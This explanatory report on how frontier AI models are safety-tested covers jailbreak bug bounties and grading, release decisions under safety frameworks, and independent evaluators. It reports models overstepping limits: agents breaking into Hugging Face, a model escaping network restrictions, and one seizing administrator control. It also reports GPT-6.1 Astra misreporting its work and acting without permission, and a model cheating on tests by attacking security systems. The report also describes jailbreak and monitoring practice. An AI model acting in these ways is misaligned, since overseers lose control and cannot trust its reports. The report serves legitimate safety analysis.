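In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned the series into a continuing private programme and doubled the prize. The announcement gave no results from earlier rounds. OpenAI may have raised the prize because nobody had won it, because too few good bug hunters had applied, or because it values a jailbreak of a stronger model more.

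### Proof when the answers vary

A software flaw can usually be reproduced every time under the same conditions, so one demonstration is enough. But a language model's output is partly random, so an attack that worked for the bounty hunter may fail when the developer's staff try it.

For hijacked agents, OpenAI's answer is the 50 per cent rule. The announcement doesn't fix the number of tries, and with few tries the rule is close to a lottery for attacks near the line. If staff accept any attack that succeeds in at least half their tries, the chances of acceptance are:

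| True success rate | With 10 tries | With 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 37% | 3% |
| 50% | 62% | 54% |
| 60% | 83% | 98% |

A hundred tries settle most cases, but they cost staff time on every report, including the worthless ones.

The rule also excludes some serious attacks. A hijack that works 10 per cent of the time is far below the threshold, but if an attacker hides it in a web page that a thousand agents read, about a hundred of them will follow its instructions. For attacks that are easy to repeat, the expected number of victims would be a better test than the success rate, although it is harder to estimate. With a fixed percentage, hunters can check for themselves whether an attack qualifies before they report it.

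Models and filters also change between the report and the check. According to *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), Anthropic gives its hunters free access to a version of its most advanced model that matches the live one, including its current filters. Hunters therefore attack what the public uses, but a jailbreak may fail a few days after it is found because engineers have updated a filter for an unrelated reason. For a public challenge in February 2025, Anthropic instead left its filters unchanged for the whole week. That made results easier to confirm, but it also made the attackers' job easier than it would have been in real life.

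A bounty also needs a way to judge whether an answer is harmful enough to count. In the February challenge, which Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes, the company's model Claude compared each answer with one from a model that had no safeguards, and passed it if the two shared enough detail. Claude refused to grade about 1 per cent of the submissions, and 10 per cent of those for one question. Most hunters submitted again. Anthropic later worked out that a better grader would have changed the result for 0.26 per cent of all submissions. That share is small, but only a handful of people reached the last question, where one wrong grade could have decided a prize.

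### Triage, payment and repair

OpenAI's safety and security teams sort incoming reports together and can move a report from one programme to the other, so a hunter who picks the wrong form can still get the reward.

Anthropic's standing jailbreak bounty pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak in biology. The amount depends on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are. Anthropic judges this against an internal rubric that hunters don't see, so they can't work out in advance what a finding will earn. The rubric stops Anthropic from paying the full amount for answers that sound confident but are wrong, which a simple count of answered questions would not.

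Anthropic opened a separate channel for hacking-related jailbreaks on the bounty platform HackerOne in mid-2026, alongside its draft severity scale. The scale includes a score for how easy a jailbreak is to discover, which can be hard to assign during triage. According to Anthropic, a technique that a trusted reporter keeps secret can score 0, while one so easy to find that it might as well be public gets the maximum score. A simple trick that a trusted bounty hunter reports and keeps secret fits both descriptions. The higher score is safer because other people could still find the trick on their own.

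Developers and hunters also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. Soon after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the well-known hacker Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots of what looked like answers on hacking, chemistry and explosives. An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the post didn't demonstrate a jailbreak, because a true jailbreak must get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help. This is a reasonable standard for paying a bounty, but it lets the developer decide, after seeing the evidence, whether its own safeguard has failed.

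Repair is the least visible step. OpenAI says it reproduces reported jailbreaks, takes measures against them and tests again. Anthropic retrained a filter after researchers at Amazon reported, outside any bounty, a way round Fable 5's hacking filters. The retrained filter blocked the technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also stopped more harmless coding requests, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Patches for ordinary software seldom have this side effect. If every report leads to a slightly broader filter, a successful bounty could make the model noticeably less useful.

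A fix may also fail, or stop working in a later model. A security researcher who reported two jailbreaks to Anthropic says the company marked them "resolved". Shortly before Anthropic's stock market flotation in November 2026, the researcher retried one of them and found that the same prompts still worked on Claude. According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek account of the case, the company did not answer the researcher's emails. The original fix may never have worked, or a newer model may have reintroduced the weakness. Developers could catch reintroduced weaknesses by testing each new model against every past jailbreak.

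The bounty company 0DIN buys jailbreaks from hunters and tries its whole catalogue on new models as they come out. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 130 of the catalogue's jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5, where the test ended early because Anthropic suspended access. 0DIN sells a scanner based on the catalogue, so it profits when customers worry about old jailbreaks, but its figures still show a steep fall. They provide little evidence about new attacks, because the catalogue holds only jailbreaks that someone has already found.

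### What does an unclaimed prize show?

If nobody wins the prize, a developer can present that as evidence that its safeguard is strong. Anthropic has published enough about its own tests for readers to check how good that evidence is.

| Safeguard tested | Testers | Effort | Top prize | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype filters | 183 | Over 3,000 hours | $15,000 | None |
| Updated filters, February 2025 | 339 | About 3,700 hours | $20,000 | One |
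| Fable 5's hacking filters, 2026 | Not given | Over 1,000 hours | Not given | None |

In the first test, participants spent two months trying to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was protected by filters, to answer ten forbidden questions, and none found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic then invited the public to attack a newer version of the filters, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody cleared all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days, and Anthropic judged that one of the four had a universal jailbreak.

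Suppose that the first safeguard had been exactly as weak as the second. In the public challenge, one participant in 339 succeeded. At that rate, the chance that all 183 hunters in the first test would fail is:

(1 − 1/339)^183 ≈ 0.58

Counting hours instead of people puts the chance of no winner at about 0.44. The prize therefore had a roughly even chance of going unclaimed even if the prototype safeguard was no stronger than one that was broken within a week. The prototype may well have been stronger, since it refused far more harmless requests, but the lack of a winner could not have shown this. The estimate is also very uncertain because it relies on a rate based on one success.

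As with FAR.AI's zeros, the lack of a winner on Fable 5 only sets an upper limit on the plausible success rate, about three per 1,000 hours, or one every 330 hours. The result is consistent with a safeguard that an average participant would break after eight weeks of full-time work, which a criminal group could manage.

Testers also differ widely in skill, which averages don't show. The UK AI Security Institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for hacking requests on GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder. On Fable 5, where the bounty had produced nothing, Anthropic acknowledged that the institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first look. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the US think tank CNAS, adds that the institute had a jailbreak for single messages within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. The institute's specialists found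 out more about the safeguard in a few days than bounty hunters did in 1,000 hours. Developers that report testing hours should therefore also report who did the testing.

Whether good hunters take part depends partly on money. Anthropic paid $55,000 for the public challenge, more than it had promised, because it decided to reward all four people who cleared the questions. That is about $15 per hour of work across all participants, and 335 of the 339 got nothing. If one person had won the $15,000 in the earlier test, the average would have been about $5 an hour. A hunter who thinks 40 hours of work would bring a 2 per cent chance of winning OpenAI's $50,000 can expect to earn $25 an hour on average. Experts in both biology and jailbreaking can probably earn more as consultants, so those who take part may do it out of curiosity or for their reputation.

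A hunter who finds a jailbreak may prefer not to claim the prize. Criminals might pay more for it, or the hunter might want to use it. Pliny the Liberator published the Fable 5 screenshots at once and got worldwide attention, which a confidential report would not have brought. There seems to be no reliable market price for a universal biology jailbreak, but OpenAI's spending gives some idea of the value of finding one. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of computing on high-end chips to search for universal jailbreaks automatically. At an assumed $1 an hour, that would cost over $700,000, or fourteen times the prize.

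An unclaimed prize is good evidence that a model is hard to break if many skilled people have tried hard to win it, the reward beats their other options, and the developer publishes the participation figures. Without those figures, it shows only that nobody has submitted a winning report.

### Vetting and silence

OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement for the GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 prizes covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Participants in Anthropic's programme may say that it exists and that they are in it, but they need permission to reveal any jailbreak (even one that Anthropic has resolved), the questions, details of the filters or the names of other participants. Anthropic may keep and publish whatever participants submit.

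Much of this is done for good reason. A successful biology report contains both the dangerous answers and the method for getting them. That method may also work on other companies' models, where nobody has yet built a defence. Anthropic raised another reason for vetting after its public challenge. A real attacker can check a model's instructions only by following them, which is slow and difficult, whereas participants in the challenge learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough. An open biology bounty with such a grader could help a malicious participant separate good instructions from bad ones.

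Vetting also shrinks the pool of hunters. OpenAI's form asks for name, affiliation and experience, which puts self-taught hobbyists at a disadvantage, although some of the best jailbreakers have been hobbyists. Developers could reduce this problem by holding open challenges on harmless stand-in questions and inviting the winners to the private programme.

Requiring researchers to stay silent is harder to defend once the developer has fixed the flaw. The researcher who found that a "resolved" jailbreak still worked could say so publicly. Someone bound by Anthropic's bounty terms would have needed permission from the company, which had an obvious interest in refusing.

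Anthropic takes a different approach to flaws that it finds in other companies' software. From 2027, it will give those companies 30 days before it discloses a serious flaw, according to *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026). Its reason is that AI makes others more likely to find the same flaw. This reasoning also applies to jailbreaks, because keeping a jailbreak secret protects the public for less time if others are likely to rediscover it.

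A software patch fixes a specific vulnerability, but variants of a jailbreak may keep working after the repair, so publishing the method could do harm for longer. This supports a longer disclosure deadline for jailbreak methods, or no deadline for those in biology, but it doesn't justify keeping results secret. Anthropic's account of its February 2025 challenge gives the number of participants, the hours they spent, their successes and the payments. A developer could publish the same figures for a private bounty, along with the time each repair took, without helping an attacker.

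### Legal protection and shared reports

A bounty offers researchers both money and permission to attack a model's safeguards. Developers' terms normally forbid such attacks, so a researcher who tries one uninvited may lose an account or face a lawsuit. The bounty's rules remove that threat for researchers who are accepted into the program and stay within its scope, but they don't protect a researcher who notices a serious flaw in a product the bounty leaves out.

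*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposes to close this gap with a legal safe harbour, a developer's promise not to punish people who test its systems in good faith and follow published rules. It also proposes that developers should accept reports on a wide range of flaws, whether or not they pay for them. A standard report form would help staff reproduce and sort flaws faster, and the paper recommends better ways to pass each report on to every company the flaw affects.

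The main objection to safe harbour is that an attacker could claim to be a researcher after getting caught. A developer can reduce this risk by requiring people to report promptly, stop once they have proved the flaw, and leave other users' data alone. Someone who kept a jailbreak secret for months would then have no protection. A firmer limit is that safe harbour binds only the developer that offers it. It can't stop a prosecutor, or another company whose systems the researcher touched, from taking legal action. Under OpenAI's safety bounty, for example, hunters who test connections between its agents and outside services must also obey those services' terms.

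The case for sharing reports is stronger, because jailbreaks often work on several companies' models. In April 2025 the CERT Coordination Center, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that publishes alerts about software flaws, warned of two jailbreaks that affected several AI services (CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025)). Such a warning reaches every company but can't make any of them finish a fix. The jailbreak that still worked on Claude in November 2026 has the same name as one of the two, and the researcher had worked with the same university's CERT team. If it is the same jailbreak, it had been public for a year and a half by then.

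Under a private bounty, a hunter who sells a jailbreak to one developer and signs its non-disclosure agreement can't warn the others, even if their models are more exposed. Those developers may never find out about it. CNAS wants two US government bodies, CAISI and the National Security Agency, to collect reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, test them on models across the industry, grade their severity and decide what to publish. Neither has a product to defend, so their grades would help with disputes like the one over Fable 5. But a central store of working jailbreaks would be a valuable target for thieves, and some researchers may be unwilling to report to an intelligence agency that has its own uses for hacking tools. An independent centre that received reports from all developers' bounties would avoid the second problem, provided the developers changed their non-disclosure agreements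 to allow it.

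## How are the results used before and after release?

Developers use test results to decide whether a model can move to its next stage, such as internal use or public release. A bad result can lead to stronger safeguards, access for a limited group, a delay or no release. Developers usually make these decisions themselves, under rules they wrote. Testing continues after release because products change and attackers find new methods.

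### Tests at each stage

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into three stages. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves from one to the next.

| Stage | Who uses the model | What the tests need to show | What OpenAI relies on most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated computer environments | The model can't get out of its environment | Isolation and monitoring |
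| Internal deployment | Staff, for practical work | The model stays within its instructions when it can reach real systems | The model's own training, monitoring and limits on access |
| External deployment | Customers | Outsiders can't misuse the model, and it acts safely for them | The same, plus safeguards against misuse |

The research stage got less attention until July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a hacking test. OpenAI has since cut its frontier training off from the live internet. It also red-teams the training environment by having teams of its strongest models try to escape from it. Engineers use the results to identify which gaps to close before they train a more capable model there.

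Testing did not find every gap in time. On 20 September an OpenAI research model in training got past the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half more hours. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It now has a system called Control Room that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. The system would have helped less in September if staff spent most of the delay working out what the alert meant, before anyone could give that order.

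OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a "blocking" alignment evaluation that GPT-6 Astra had to pass before staff could use it. The evaluation tested whether the model acts as its developer and users intend. OpenAI had good reason to require this. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws* reports that an experimental version of Astra gained administrator-level control over parts of OpenAI's infrastructure during internal testing, and that staff did not notice at once.

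OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers should have to document a model's safety before they continue a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards good results. The company's long-term aim is a full safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, set out three arguments that a safety case can use, and each depends on a different kind of test:

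- The model is unable to cause the harm. Dangerous-capability evaluations supply the evidence.
- The model is able to cause the harm, but safeguards prevent it. Red teaming and bug bounties supply the evidence.
- The model is unlikely to attempt the harm. Alignment evaluations supply the evidence, though this argument doesn't cover a person who deliberately misuses the model.

Once a model crosses a capability threshold, the developer loses the first argument and has to rely on the other two.

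### What happens when a model crosses a threshold

By late 2025, twelve companies had published safety frameworks, which set out the capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Stelling and colleagues describe the ideal form as a pair of measurable conditions. For example, a company might promise that if a model can take over a well-defended network without help, it won't release the model until the safeguards block 99 per cent of experts' jailbreak attempts. Outsiders could check a promise like that, but most actual promises are vaguer.

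The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main capability levels. OpenAI won't release a model that reaches "High" until safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risks. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs such safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. A model this capable could do harm before release if someone stole it or if it acted without permission.

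GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI treated as Critical. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached this level of hacking capability, which was enough to trigger precautions. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused any activity with the model that did not meet stricter security requirements.

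OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports more evidence. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that some of the answers had been in the training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws while taking it. In separate expert-led assessments, it also broke through the defences of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September.

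It released the model two days later. The Critical rating raises the standard that safeguards have to meet, but it does not forbid release. OpenAI had used the previous weeks to strengthen them:

- It trained the model to resist jailbreaks better. On OpenAI's hacking jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, against 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.
- It added monitors that read the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task.
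- It limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow.

The monitors can mistake legitimate work for misuse, even when the work has nothing to do with security. When this happens, ChatGPT users may have to review the action, while a task running through the API stops, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20 per cent.

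The evidence on Astra's behaviour was mixed. OpenAI set very hard hacking tasks that left a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of the tests and Astra in none. But Mint reported that AISI found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol, in simulations, to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, in which the attacker tampers with software that other people will install. Both findings can be true because a model can improve on the temptation its developer tests for and get worse on another.

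### Who decides

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. The company's leaders can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees their decision. The executives responsible for revenue therefore also have the main say over release. The November 2026 account is looser, stating only that the group "may" review decisions about whether protections are sufficient.

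Outsiders can't easily tell how much influence the specialists have. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists. OpenAI is also rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* notes that much of the framework dates from 2023, when its highest thresholds were still hypothetical.

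The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework has a similar structure, with thresholds called critical capability levels. When a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case before an external launch. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, it also does this review for large-scale internal use. Anthropic's policy changed more in 2026. It now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what the company thinks the whole industry should do, and it relies more on regular public reports about risk. All three companies treat a crossed threshold as a reason for more protection and judge for themselves whether that protection is enough.

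### Claude Mythos Preview: access for a few

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release it generally. It gave access to selected organisations, many of which build or maintain widely used software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model.

The evidence was Mythos Preview's skill at hacking. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. AISI's tests supported the claim of a large advance, since the model was the first to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack.

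Anthropic restricted the model's release at its own discretion. It wrote in the system card that its scaling policy had not required the restriction.

Restricting access to a model has an advantage over filters, because attackers can't jailbreak a model they can't reach. But it gives defenders only a head start, which helps only if they fix the flaws before other developers build similarly capable models. Some defenders may also be left out. A small hospital's software supplier may need the help as much as a large technology company does, but is less likely to get access.

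Outside parties can also push a developer to limit a release. According to the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 in June 2026 to a small group of trusted partners because the US government asked it to.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: no release

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on 28 September it confirmed that it had shelved the model. The reason was the model's behaviour rather than dangerous capabilities.

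In internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave a false account of what it had and hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking permission. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it sometimes used external tools or services when this could be unsafe. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and telling users what it had done.

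The same model had become better at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up early, which may be related to the decline. An agent that encounters a restriction can stop and ask or look for a workaround, and training that rewards persistence may encourage workarounds even when the restriction is there for a reason. Jain described the balance as difficult, and OpenAI planned to investigate the cause of the decline.

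This is the clearest recent case of tests stopping a release, and it disrupted OpenAI's plans to put the model into both ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. Jain referred to a bar for release but gave no figure for it, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short or whether OpenAI would hold the next model to the same standard. OpenAI also kept the underlying model for further work, so the decision protected customers but did not remove the risks of using the model internally.

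### GPT-6.2 Astra: release with tighter limits

OpenAI released the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November 2026 with a Critical rating for hacking. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) gives some of the evidence. The model ran code of its choice in 53.5 per cent of attempts on flaws in Chrome and its JavaScript engine that became public between June and August, compared with 31.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. Irregular found that it could discover and exploit unknown flaws in widely used systems, including a flaw that let a malicious phone app read private data without permission. None of the models solved Irregular's 15 hardest challenges. AISI's Zero Energy results, which came out after the release, also supported the rating.

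The model's weaker resistance to jailbreaks counted against release. OpenAI responded by adjusting which requests the model refuses, but this is only a partial remedy. Refusing more requests gives less help to people who ask directly, but someone with a jailbreak, which is a way to bypass refusals, may be able to get past the new ones too.

OpenAI also restricted access. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes two tiers of Daybreak, its programme for people who do authorised security work: Blue for most defenders, and Red for more specialised research into flaws and attacks. thezvi notes that, at launch, OpenAI planned to offer a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer refusals only to a smaller group with separate approval for Red. OpenAI concedes that GPT-6.2 Astra is less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security tasks, although it is better at hacking.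 Defenders outside the approved group therefore lost some help with the new model.

The decision is hard to compare with the one on GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was about as well aligned as GPT-6 Astra on most tests, but more often failed to mention obstacles in reports on its work. An incomplete report is less serious than a false one, and the rate may have been much lower than in the shelved model. Without figures for both models on the same tests, readers have to trust that OpenAI applied the same standard to each.

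GPT-6.2 Astra was also OpenAI's first public model to reach the High threshold for self-improvement, the ability to help build better AI. Before expanding internal use of the model in Codex, OpenAI assessed its behaviour, improved the isolation of its research environments and introduced Control Room.

### How far do the frameworks bind a developer?

A promise to pause is the hardest part of a framework to keep, because a developer that pauses falls behind its competitors. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, committed it to pausing if its models' abilities outgrew its safeguards, but in February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It argued that if it stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and it would lose the ability to do safety research on the most capable models.

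If Anthropic paused for a year and a less careful company took its customers and researchers, the world might be no safer. But a pause would still remove the danger from Anthropic's next model, including the danger that someone steals it. A commitment that depends on what competitors do is also weakest when competition is most intense, which is when a company is most tempted to cut corners.

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 gives limited evidence on this. It paused some of its frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, held back its largest run until 28 August, and stopped again for 11 days in September, without waiting for other companies to do the same. A developer can evidently pause briefly on its own, but Anthropic's argument concerns long pauses, which no leading company has tried. That argument supports a joint slowdown, and Rai reports that in September the chief executives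 of OpenAI and Anthropic joined other industry leaders in calling for slower development.

Stelling and colleagues had found the frameworks weak before Anthropic's change. They scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and Cohere last with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent. The gap between that score and the median suggests that much of the weakness comes from companies' choices, since at least one competitor had already made each of the stronger commitments.

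Several of the weak points concern how test results lead to decisions:

- Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and it was unclear who had the final say or a veto.
- No company scored above 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept. Many relied on words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them.
- Several measured risk relative to their competitors, which could let the whole industry's standards fall together.
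- Seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors.
- Only Anthropic described in detail a senior executive responsible for risk.

The scores measure what companies wrote down, and a company could do more than it promises, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, or less. The scores also involve judgement, and nuclear power is a demanding comparison for such a young industry. But they show why the decisions on the two Astra models are hard to assess. If a framework does not state what result would stop a release, nobody outside the company can show that it broke its promise.

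### ChatGPT Agent: a flaw that testers found after release

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web and operates a computer for its user. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI's red team plan*, 16 researchers with relevant doctorates submitted 110 attacks, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds, and engineers put fixes in place before launch.

AISI had been testing ChatGPT Agent's biological safeguards since May. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how AISI repeatedly attacked a prototype and OpenAI strengthened it after each round. Over the summer AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, which OpenAI was also about to release. The reports led OpenAI to change product settings, train its filters further and change how it enforces its rules. By the end, AISI could still find universal jailbreaks,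 but finding them required sophisticated methods and set off so many warnings that an ordinary user would probably have been banned along the way.

CAISI, AISI's US counterpart, used early access to ChatGPT Agent to learn how the system was built. Its team then attacked the released product and found two new security flaws. The testers first thought that other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but later found that they could combine them with a method of hijacking the AI agent. The combined attack worked about half the time.

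In certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on other websites where the user had logged in. CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

The case shows why developers should not be quick to dismiss a finding that looks harmless. A conventional security team might have rated the two flaws as minor, and an AI red team might never have looked for them. CAISI's testers had both kinds of expertise, and they used ChatGPT Agent to help look for flaws.

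Extensive testing before release still missed a way to take over a user's session. The biologists were looking for dangerous answers, so they had little reason to look for that kind of flaw. Early access still helped, because the testers already understood the system when they began to attack the finished product.

The speed of the repair is encouraging, but OpenAI reported it itself, without saying whether CAISI attacked the repaired product. The repair was quick because the flaws were partly in ordinary software and the product ran on OpenAI's computers, so engineers could protect every user with one change. A weakness in the model itself would probably have taken longer to fix.

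### When does a result expire?

A test result describes one version of a system, under particular conditions, at one time. It can become out of date even if the developer doesn't change the model.

| What changes | Example | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| The model | GPT-6.2 Astra resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra | Safeguards, including against old jailbreaks |
| The product | A chatbot gains access to its user's email | Prompt injection, and what a hijacked model could do |
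| Elicitation | Users find better prompts or build better supporting software | Dangerous capabilities |
| Known attacks | Someone publishes a new kind of jailbreak | Safeguards |
| The test | Models reach 100 per cent, or the answers leak into training data | Capabilities, with new tasks |

Better hacking tools can increase the danger as much as a new model does, because small gains on each step of a long attack greatly raise the chance of completing it. An evaluation done before the tools existed would understate the danger, even if the model hadn't changed. Stelling and colleagues make the same point about safeguards, which may need updating when attackers improve even if the model's abilities stay constant.

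Developers keep their results current in several ways. OpenAI tests new models against the jailbreaks it found in earlier rounds. On 22 September 2026, less than three weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, it noted in the system card that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations and added the model's results on the new versions. Ongoing bug bounties bring in attacks that the developer did not anticipate.

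Most safety frameworks also say when to test. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists timetables for evaluation, including during training and after deployment, among their common features. A timetable is easy to check, but testing at fixed intervals can miss a sudden change. For example, a developer that tests every six months would need an extra test if it gave its model a new tool after two months.

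Ongoing public comparisons, such as Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, can help customers who would otherwise depend on the developer's system card. The tracker tests every model in the same way, so a customer choosing between models can learn more from it than from two companies' separate tests.

If Gray Swan keeps the tracker's attacks the same, developers can train their models to resist those particular attacks, and scores will improve more than security does. If it changes the attacks, it will need to retest older models too, or scores from different dates won't be comparable. Gray Swan can publish a bad score, but the developer decides whether to act on it.

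### Why developers can't recall released weights

These responses work only if the developer still controls the model. OpenAI can repair ChatGPT Agent for everyone, tighten GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals, ban an account or withdraw a model. A developer gives up these options when it publishes a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. It can publish a safer version and ask websites to delete the old one, but it can't change or delete the copies people have already downloaded. Users can also train a copy further to remove its refusals.

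Tests before release therefore have to cover a much longer period. Suppose that a model can do hacking tasks that take a skilled person 10 hours, that the danger threshold is 40 hours, and that better tools and prompts raise the model's effective ability by 50 per cent a year. It will cross the threshold after *n* years, where:

10 × 1.5^*n* = 40, so *n* ≈ 3.4

A company that runs the model on its own computers will probably have replaced it by then, and can test it again every few months in the meantime. If the weights were published, copies will still be in circulation, and the developer can't recall them whatever later tests find. A margin that is adequate for a hosted model may therefore be too small for an open-weight one. The figures in this example are invented.

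Supporters of open weights can reply, often correctly, that much better models will exist by then, so an old one will add little to what attackers can do. This is a reason to worry less about models well behind the frontier. It is less reassuring for a model that is among the best when it is released, because attackers can use it at once, while defenders may need months to repair the flaws that attackers find with it. The developer of such a model has to test it and allow a margin for error before publishing the weights.

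## Who does the testing, and how independent are they?

Developers' own staff, paid contractors, nonprofit evaluators, government institutes and unpaid researchers all test frontier models. The testers with the most access are usually the least independent, because developers control access to everything they have not released and can attach conditions to it. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Each company chose its evaluators, and OpenAI set much tighter limits than Anthropic.

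### Five kinds of tester

| Tester | Access | Time | Who chooses the questions | Right to publish | Source of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house team | Unreleased models, training records, colleagues | Throughout development | The developer | The developer decides | Salary, often with shares |
| Paid contractor | Whatever the contract allows | Usually days or weeks | Contractor and developer agree a scope | Usually needs the developer's approval | Fees from the developer |
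| Nonprofit evaluator | From a model before release to employee-like access | Days to months | The evaluator, within an agreed scope | Ranges from approval needed to no veto | Donations and grants, sometimes fees or free use of models |
| Government institute | Unreleased models, by voluntary agreement | Days to months | The institute | Publishes some results, often after release | Taxes |
| Unpaid researcher | Released products and downloadable models | No limit | The researcher | Free, unless a bounty's terms forbid it | Own money or a research grant |

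In-house testers can start before anyone outside knows a model exists. Their weakness is that their employer decides what to do about a bad result and whether to publish it.

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in fees or free use of its models, although some decline. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), no payment depends on the results. The company also published extracts from its contracts, which require assessors to get written approval before they publish. Assessors must keep confidential the contract's terms and any results from a model that is still unreleased when they want to publish. If OpenAI shelves a model, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra, assessors under these terms would need its permission to reveal what they found. One extract ends the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets.

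Testers often have little time. SecureBio agreed to spend five business days on GPT-6 Astra before its release but got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). It had to narrow its work. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluation conditions, independent testers often need at least 20 business days.

METR takes no payment from AI companies, and in August 2026 it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months. Having its own funding lets it risk offending a developer, but it still needs developers' consent to test unreleased models and relies on them for free computing. METR has acknowledged that this reliance gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

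Government institutes are in a similar position. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that let the US institute now called CAISI test their models before and after release, but the testing was voluntary. The institute later authorised the company Scale AI to run evaluations on its behalf. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* reports that developers who used this route could choose whether to share the results with government institutes. Scale AI's main business is supplying AI training data, so the companies it tested could also be its customers.

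Unpaid researchers can choose any question and publish unfavorable findings the same day. However, they have only the access the public has, and they may need a developer's promise of legal protection before they can test safely.

### What more access reveals

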